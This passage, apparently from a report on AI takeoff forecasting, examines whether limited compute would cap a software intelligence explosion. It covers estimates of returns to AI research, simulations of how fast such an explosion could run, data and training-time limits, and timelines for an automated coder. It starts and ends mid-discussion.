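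They also try a version in which the second input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Each such experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

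A made-up example shows how changing the unit can reverse the answer. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training runs grow a thousandfold. A company responds by using a thousand times as much research compute per researcher. If we measure research input in units of compute, its price fell tenfold and its use per researcher rose a thousandfold, so σ is 3.

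We can instead count experiments that each use 1 percent of the compute of a frontier training run. Each one takes a thousand times as much compute as before, and compute costs a tenth as much, so each experiment costs a hundred times as much. The company still runs the same number per researcher despite the hundredfold rise in price, so σ is 0, even though the company bought the same chips in both calculations.

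Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The data for the first are better. But if that version were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely.

Neither version has good data on research compute, because companies don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu estimated that each company's research compute was one third of its training compute every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The true ratio could be very different. If final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, its other research used nine times as much compute as those runs.

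An error in the ratio that is the same every year doesn't bias the estimates, because it only changes the constant. But a ratio that drifted over the decade could bias both estimates, especially the second. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs the second version is supposed to study, never changes. In a regression that already controls for training compute, only staff numbers then still vary. The staff figures include people in operations and product jobs, whose share of the workforce may well have changed as these companies began to sell products.

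The estimates also change when Whitfill and Wu vary their method. For the first version, σ is 2.30 with DeepMind's data alone and 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards. Calculating the price of compute differently reduces it to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and with equal weights it would bring back a ceiling of around 300 times today's speed. For the second version, uncertainty about the data allows values up to about 0.7, the same as the estimate for manufacturing.

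So we can't determine from the study how high the ceiling is, but it does show that the height depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Can researchers get more from the same chips?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of the objection, argues that researchers could learn what they need from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a company's compute. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as one at a hundredth, the company can run ten times as many tests on the same chips. That fraction could keep shrinking if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

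This should work for many ideas, but perhaps not for those that help more in larger training runs, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the gain in software efficiency. A small test of such an idea might still show an improvement but understate it. An idea that works in large models but fails in small ones is a more serious problem, because small tests would lead the company to reject it. Training on human ratings probably would have failed such tests.

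Davidson also expects abundant AI labour to make each experiment more useful. The AI could come up with better ideas, plan each test more carefully, stop failing runs early and make all the code more efficient. In the formula, the ceiling is proportional to E, so learning twice as much from every experiment doubles the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, researchers would have to learn about five times as much from each experiment as they do now to raise the ceiling from 6 to 30.

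He cites a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six, without any extra compute. That is slightly above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4, and the gain could be larger if AI became better than the best human researcher. However, eight guesses are weak evidence. A sceptic can also accept the whole gain but argue that it happens only once. After the AI has planned every experiment about as well as possible, the company would again have to wait for more chips, and the remaining problems would be harder.

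The reply that does most damage to the formula concerns software efficiency. When a recipe becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a test model of the same capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many tests. It can also run more AI workers if the improvement makes them cheaper to run. Both inputs then rise together. If software efficiency multiplies both by A, the formula becomes

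[a × (A × E)^ρ + (1 − a) × (A × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A factors out of the brackets for any value of ρ, so research effort can keep rising without new chips. Whether progress would also keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

But this works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain useful. The better recipe also improves the frontier model, so an experiment with 1 percent of that model's compute takes as many chips as before. As Whitfill and Wu point out, efficiency gains therefore don't change the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. A company could avoid this by keeping its test models at the same capability while its frontier models improved, but the tests would gradually become less relevant to the models it wanted to build. With a low elasticity, experiments would also remain the bottleneck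 if the cost of running AI workers fell much faster than the cost of training test models.

Finally, a company may not need large experiments at all. Davidson mentions better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) and a cycle in which AI produces the data for training its successor. These are separate routes to better AI, and a company needs only one that isn't bottlenecked by compute. Both still use compute, though. For example, AI has to run to write training data, and the company has to train a model on that data to find out whether it is any good.

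### How far can the formula be trusted?

Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Automating research could multiply labour by thousands while compute stayed the same, and nobody has tested the constant-elasticity formula over such a range. Davidson calls the extrapolation "truly heroic". This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling calculated from factory data, but it applies equally to the lack of a ceiling in Cobb-Douglas, which comes only from its formula.

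Most of these estimates also measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, economies behave more as if ρ were 0. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory that suddenly gets many more workers, for example, has to use its old machines at first. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks because they would think so fast.

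The comparison is imperfect, because economies add capital as well as labour in the long run, while a software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Developing a new way of doing research might also require experiments. In principle, unlimited AI researchers could replace experimental compute completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, but they run on chips too, and would use vastly more compute than the experiment itself.

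Another problem is that the economic estimates count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as alike. AI workers would probably improve in quality as well as number, and one excellent idea can make many experiments unnecessary. Davidson therefore expects compute to become a bottleneck later if workers get better and faster than if they only become more numerous. This argument is more convincing for quality than for speed, because a week-long training run still takes a week even if the researcher thinks 30 times as fast.

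Davidson also tests the estimates by asking what they imply. If ρ were −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers with today's chips couldn't make software progress even six times as fast. He finds any ceiling on this speed-up below 10 times implausible and has doubts about ceilings below 30, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on thinking through what such researchers could do and on talking to people in the field. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling, and no observation so far rules that out.

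Even within Davidson's preferred range for ρ, compute could eventually matter a great deal. The value of ρ matters less at first, but with 100,000 times as much labour, progress is 316 times as fast at ρ = 0 and only 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. In 2025 he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

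### What happened when compute grew faster than labour?

The history of AI covers a much wider range than the economic data. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current boom, on two graphics cards. By 2025, the compute available for AI experiments had grown roughly 100 million times, and the number of people working on frontier AI had grown 1,000 to 10,000 times. Their useful labour had grown less, perhaps 100 times, because larger groups duplicate some work.

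If labour and compute were hard to substitute, such uneven growth should at some point have made adding more of one of them nearly useless. Suppose the two mattered equally in 2025. With ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.2 percent. The speedup is 4 percent with ρ = −0.2 and 41 percent under Cobb-Douglas. It's hard to believe that extra researchers were almost useless in 2012, when the field was small and had many simple ideas left to try.

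If we assume instead that labour and compute mattered equally in 2012, doubling today's experiment compute would add only 0.2 percent, and companies wouldn't be spending several times as much on compute as on staff. With a low elasticity, compute's share of research budgets should also have fallen as chips became cheaper, but spending on compute has soared. This is strong evidence against a low elasticity between labour and raw compute.

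This evidence is much weaker if near-frontier experiments are what matter. The largest training runs have grown about as fast as companies' total compute, or faster, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run may have stayed flat or fallen. If that number stayed flat while useful labour grew tenfold, and the two mattered equally at the start, then at ρ = −0.4 experiments would now matter about 2.5 times as much as labour, which is quite believable. It would also explain why companies keep spending more on compute, since they would need more just to run the same number of experiments.

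Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't.

However, a leading company could have kept up its own experiments by spending more. If the cost of its largest run rose from $1 million to $100 million, it could still do 500 tests at a thousandth of that scale by raising its budget for them from $500,000 to $50 million. The field also hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have hidden a growing shortage of experiments. The history therefore makes it unlikely that progress depends on the *world's* total number of near-frontier experiments, but a single company's progress could still depend on how many it runs itself.

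In this version too, a low ceiling implies that labour matters much more below today's level than above it. At ρ = −0.4, making every researcher ten times slower would cut progress to a quarter of its current speed, while making them all ten times faster would only raise it by a factor of 2.4. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of labour began to run out just at the level human researchers now provide. A sceptic could answer that companies choose how many researchers to hire for the compute they have, so they tend to stop near the point where more labour would be of little use. That is a fair answer about the number of researchers, but it works less well for their speed and talent, because no company can hire people who think ten times as fast.

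### Has the shortage begun?

Anthropic's recent progress gives a rough test of the lowest ceilings. If AI labour alone made its software progress twice as fast, the low end of the range Cotra uses, the ceiling must be above 2. If it made progress three times as fast, the high end, the ceiling must be above 3, which with equal weights rules out any ρ below about −0.63. If, as Tadepalli argues, Anthropic also added a lot of experiment compute, the same progress would be consistent with a lower ceiling.

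METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, it also saw no strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR thought the company would buy enough chips or need fewer.

The difference matters because a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without new chips, while Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If its experiment compute also quadrupled, a ceiling of 6 times today's speed would rise to about 23 times. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier models, and training runs also quadrupled in size, the ceiling would stay at 6 times.

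A year without a bottleneck would be evidence against the lowest ceilings but would provide little evidence about the higher ones. At ρ = −0.2, a company with a hundred times today's labour would still be at less than a fifth of its maximum speed. Its researchers could see progress speed up every month and still have no sign of where the acceleration would stop.

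## Would progress keep speeding up after research is fully automated?

Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company can't add chips. When the AI workers double software efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many workers, so research labour doubles. But the workers have used up some of the easier ideas, so the next doubling will take more research than the last. Progress speeds up if it takes less than twice as much research, and slows down if it takes more than twice as much.

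The balance depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling efficiency takes 1/1.4 of a doubling in cumulative effort. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64, times as much research as the one before. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so it finishes in 82 percent of the time (1.64/2). If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research, and a doubled workforce takes 35 percent longer. In general:

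time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, while an r below 1 makes each doubling take longer. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 87 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
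| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.9 months | 4.0 months | 1.0 month |

Software becomes eight times as efficient after three doublings, which take 25 months if r is 0.7 and 15 months if r is 1.4. The difference is modest at first but grows very large by the tenth doubling.

The same condition follows from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research drives technology. With A for software efficiency and E for research labour, it reads:

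rate of change of A ∝ E^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). That growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1.

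The table assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.4, each doubling would take 91 percent as long as the one before, instead of 82 percent. So r determines whether progress speeds up, and both r and λ affect how sharply it does.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out very fast progress, because automation would first add a huge amount of labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI's chips can produce a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens AI uses on a research task that takes a person a working day.

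Suppose efficiency had been doubling every three months, and this workforce makes software progress eight times as fast at first. With r at 0.7, the pace would start to fall immediately. But efficiency would double about 8 times in the first year if λ is 1, or 12 times if λ is 0.5, compared with 4 times a year at the earlier rate.

### What values of r have researchers found?

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort every nine, r is 1.5. Both rates are hard to measure.

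In Forethought's March 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered evidence on efficiency from several fields. The compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, and every four months for Go. For language models, they chose a halving time of six months, which lies between estimates of eight months for training compute and 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

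Eth and Davidson also looked at types of algorithms outside AI and found that close to half had barely become more efficient over several decades, at least on large problems. If AI switched to very different methods, it might not keep improving as fast as it has recently.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates later in 2025 for three subfields of AI, using academic publishing to measure research effort. Their central values are between 1.2 and 1.9. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated a value below 1 for computer chess. The ranges in the table mix 90 percent intervals, 95 percent intervals and the authors' own judgements.

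| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
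| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the compute needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also share methods and data, so the seven rows are much weaker evidence than seven independent measurements would be.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

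Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's values to calculate how much progress would speed up if nothing else slowed it. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its original value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the company reaches that rate in about 17 months. It would then make as much progress in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace.

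The calculation is conservative in one way, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in labour. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Most economists assume it less than doubles the pace, and Tadepalli doesn't allow λ above 1. If λ were 0.7 and r were unchanged, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 32 months.

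The estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Some assume that software efficiency only tripled each year. Ho thinks this is too slow and estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter that it grew tenfold a year, which would roughly double r if the assumed growth in research effort stayed the same. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's main training run, and they count workers without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher could be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

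On the other hand, training runs grew rapidly over the period the data cover. If some of the progress came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs, the estimates overstate what researchers contributed, and r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Ho leans towards thinking a software intelligence explosion won't happen, mainly for this reason. He still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year, which is inside Davidson's range of 10 to 40 percent for a similar gain.

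Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found ideas that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Ideas that help only at a fixed size were worth less to them. AI workers with no prospect of more chips would have good reason to look for such ideas, though nobody knows how many exist.

### Does allowing for experiments push r below 1?

Ho and Whitfill's more basic objection to their own results is that research requires experiments as well as labour, and automation adds only labour. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research, and use that share as its weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Doubling labour alone then adds only a third of a doubling to research effort. The value of r that matters for an explosion therefore falls to a third of the original, giving 0.6 for language models and 0.4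 for computer vision.

They also tried measuring effort directly from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Software efficiency was tripling each year. These rates give an r of about 1 before the cut and 0.3 after it.

The size of the cut depends on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 lowers the estimate for language models only from 1.89 to 1.04, but it lowers the one for computer vision to 0.7. The cut would be unnecessary if better software also reduced the compute needed for useful experiments. But if experiments have to grow with the largest models, even cutting the estimates to a third may not be enough.

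Forethought's August 2025 value of 1.2 for r already allows for scarce experiment compute. But Forethought also adjusted r upward because AI workers would become smarter as well as more numerous, and there is hardly any evidence on the size of that effect.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the existing data won't settle the question, and call for experiments. One could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much less they discover with fewer chips. Another could train models on old and new data to measure how much software progress comes from data. A third could check how often an improvement found in small training runs also works in large ones, which would be expensive because only a frontier-scale run can show whether an idea works at that scale.

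### How fast and how far could it go?

A value of r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not that it accelerates for long. In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated how an explosion might unfold for Forethought. They begin when a company deploys AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold its compute fixed from then on. The result depends mainly on three quantities, and they drew thousands of combinations from these ranges:

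| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible gain in efficiency before software reaches its limits | 10^6 to 10^16 | about 10^10 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would become, the researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, averaging 5. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs or better use of small experiments, the total came to 14 times. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to software, so they convert the 5 and 14 into software speed-ups of about 10 and 28 times. Their own median estimate of the initial software speed-up is 8 times, lower than both.

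Each run of the simulation repeatedly doubles software efficiency, using r to calculate how long each doubling takes. It lowers r slightly after every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further.

Davidson and Houlden find about a 60 percent chance that the company would make more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. The chance of making three years' worth in four months is about 40 percent, and the chance of making ten years' worth in that time is about 10 percent. A year's worth means a year of progress at the recent overall rate, including the part that came from more compute. Since the simulated company gets no new chips, it needs six years' worth of software progress to match three years of overall progress.

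AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3 in another three. After full automation, a jump of that size would start from AI that already matches top human researchers. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden don't expect without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

The initial speed-up matters more to these results than readers might expect from the word "explosion". In a run where r starts at 1.2 and software can improve 10^10-fold, or about 33 doublings, r falls a little with each doubling and drops below 1 after five or six. Even if λ is 1, software progress peaks at only about 1.5 times its starting pace and then slows down. The company is still far ahead of where it would otherwise have been, mostly because its research was eight times as fast from the first day.

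The simulation also can't provide independent evidence that r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden spread their guesses for r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58 percent of that range lies above 1, so their 60 percent chance that progress accelerates is an assumption. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and describe the distance to the limits as especially uncertain. Their main conclusions held when they assumed that the company retrains each model from scratch, and when they assumed that AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The simulation holds compute fixed, so it underestimates progress for a company that keeps buying chips.

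### Cheaper workers or more capable ones?

All of these calculations treat better software as equivalent to more workers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that they describe an explosion of labour, not intelligence. Tadepalli illustrates this problem with Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

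In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company ends up with a vast supply of AI workers, but they must wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a company whose chips can run 1,000 AI workers still has 1,000, spread over more kinds of work.

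Each kind of improvement has its own r, and the lower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. For efficiency, Tadepalli assumes that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates (ln 2.5 / ln 2.4, calculated from the unrounded figures) gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

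For capability, he uses METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting value is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

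Tadepalli then made 200,000 draws, varying all the inputs within their plausible ranges. In 49 percent of them, the capability value and the efficiency value both exceeded 1. Only the capability value did in 37 percent, only the efficiency value did in 7 percent, and neither did in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and that evidence is poor.

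The more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about that outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

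Published estimates of that rate vary widely. One, based on the prices of openly available models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, is 3.2-fold a year, which would put Tadepalli's efficiency value at 1.36. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of training, is about 1.1-fold a year and would put the value at 0.1. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 13-fold a year, which would imply a value of about 3, but that fall also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins.

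Tadepalli's conclusions apply best to the period before full automation, because in his equations people always keep a small and shrinking share of the research. His equations also omit experiment compute, which makes an explosion look easier. He treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, although AI Futures Project expects such AI to drive the fastest takeoffs.

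### Several feedback loops at once

Better AI can help develop its successors in more than one way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of arrows from inputs to outputs. An arrow's strength is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the strengths of the arrows in a loop gives the loop's strength.

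More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. This loop can sustain an acceleration without new chips or researchers if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, set at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The third, how much each additional point helps research, is unknown.

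With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. To estimate how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers in early 2025 varied and were not clearly above zero, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. Going from no gain to fourfold over 16 points is an increase of about 9 percent per point, below the required 15 percent, so the loop was not yet strong enough.

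The difference between 9 and 15 understates the gap. Reaching the threshold over all 16 points would have required research effort to grow nearly twelvefold. The fourfold figure came from a staff survey, which probably overstated the gain, and it measured labour rather than total research effort. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, even Cotra's tenfold labour uplift would raise research effort only 3.2-fold if experiment compute stayed the same.

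But 9 percent is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, and the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other feedback loops could make up for a weak central one. AI can find ways to run AI more cheaply, which lets the company run more AI workers to improve its training methods. The slower loop through revenue can pay for data as well as chips. Because the strengths of these loops combine, together they could sustain an acceleration that none could alone.

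Early evidence suggests that spending more on the same AI quickly runs into diminishing returns. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns held up much better as spending rose. However, a more capable AI might find improvements that these agents missed.

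The loops can also weaken as they run. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, for example, can at most become twice as fast. Or suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost halves. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely because AI is better at some parts of model training than at others.

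Progress could also speed up in only some areas. AI might become very good at making training more efficient, a task with quick and clear feedback, without improving as fast at messier work. AI would still keep improving AI, because that loop needs only the skills used to do so. Mathematics and software would advance rapidly, while much of the economy would change little.

### Will the data run out?

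Data is a separate constraint, because even a better algorithm needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress. People can also write examples of good work for models to imitate, but they may struggle to do so once the models are better at that work than they are.

In mathematics and coding, companies have partly overcome the shortage of data by having a model attempt many problems, using a computer to check which attempts succeed, and training the model on the results. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether the new version works better. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow progress in some abilities much more than in others, which is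 another reason to expect a narrow acceleration before a broad one.

If much of past software progress came from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, future progress may depend on whether AI can keep improving the data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering internet text was probably a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about practice environments, where a model works on tasks and gets feedback. Companies are only beginning to learn how to build these, and AI could help design them.

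### How long does each new model take to train?

When r is above 1, the standard equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 82 percent as long as the one before, all of them fit into about 33 months. Nobody expects this, but the reason it can't happen also affects the more realistic part of the forecast.

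Ord traces the problem to the assumption that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. But workers get better in steps, when the company trains or upgrades them. He calls the length of a step the generation time, and proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many generations before that date. If generation times stop shrinking, this can't happen, however large the gain from each generation.

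Ord illustrates the difference with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and after four years speed is infinite. If no generation can take less than three months, however, there are only five doublings in those four years, and computers end up 32 times as fast. After that, speed keeps doubling every three months, which is still extraordinarily fast, but the doubling time no longer shrinks.

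Progress can keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each generation brings a larger gain than the last. Ord argues that this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, should be the default expectation for an intelligence explosion. (He also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values aren't comparable with those above.)

Training time could slow the acceleration well before the equations break down. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, while frontier training runs can take three months or more. If the company could upgrade its AI workers only once every three months, and everything else in the calculation stayed the same, progress would still reach a tenfold pace, but after about 27 months instead of 17.

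A company could shorten the wait by improving an existing model with further training or better tools instead of training a new one from scratch. It could also use some of its efficiency gains to train the next model faster, though that model's capabilities would then improve less. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Where would it stop?

Even with enough data and very short training runs, r must eventually fall below 1, because a chip can do only so many operations a second and learning a given skill must take some minimum number of operations. Nobody knows how far today's software is from that minimum.

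In Forethought's estimate, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Human efficiency is unlikely to be the limit, since an AI could have better data and better ways of learning than a human brain. Davidson and Houlden add another 2 to 12 factors of ten for such gains, but admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

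If r declines steadily as software approaches its limits, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the limits affect an explosion long before software reaches them. With r starting at 1.2, progress would stop accelerating after a tenfold gain in efficiency if the limit were a millionfold away, and after a gain of about 460-fold if it were 10^16-fold away. Software could still improve a great deal after that, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

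## When might the milestones arrive, and how soon would takeoff follow?

Forecasters usually predict when a milestone will arrive by choosing something they can measure today, estimating how fast it is growing, and deciding what value it would have at the milestone. AI Futures Project's simplest model uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

### From uplift to a date

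An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model tracks how far uplift exceeds 1. It assumes that this excess keeps doubling at a steady rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, work through it with the median guesses of Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He put uplift at 2, thought the excess was doubling every five months, and expected an automated coder at an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

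log2(19/1) = 4.2 doublings

4.2 doublings × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, when the post appeared, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Each input is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. For present uplift, Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the result for new recruits in METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Responses to a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, and Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for all research labour, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

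The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore doubled every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly. The surveys also covered different people, since the earlier one sampled only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool.

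The threshold of 20 is lower than the 32 that the project's full model gives in the median case. The table shows how long the wait would be with other inputs.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months, coder at 20 | Doubling every 3.5 months, coder at 20 | Doubling every 5 months, coder at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 31 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 15 months | 25 months |
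| 4 | 13 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 5 months | 4 months | 9 months |

The last row uses the labour uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic in November 2026. The excess then needs to grow only from 9 to 19, or 1.1 doublings, so the automated coder would arrive around April 2027.

This date assumes that the threshold and doubling time are right, even though the estimate of present uplift was far too low. If uplift was 10 in early November and its excess over 1 doubles every five months, it was already about 7 in mid-August, when Kokotajlo put it at 2. Cotra's figure also covers all of researchers' work, and AI helps most with coding, so coding uplift would be higher than 10 and might already have passed 20. If it has, either the threshold is too low or Cotra's estimate is too high, because Anthropic still needs its engineers.

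### Revenue and task length

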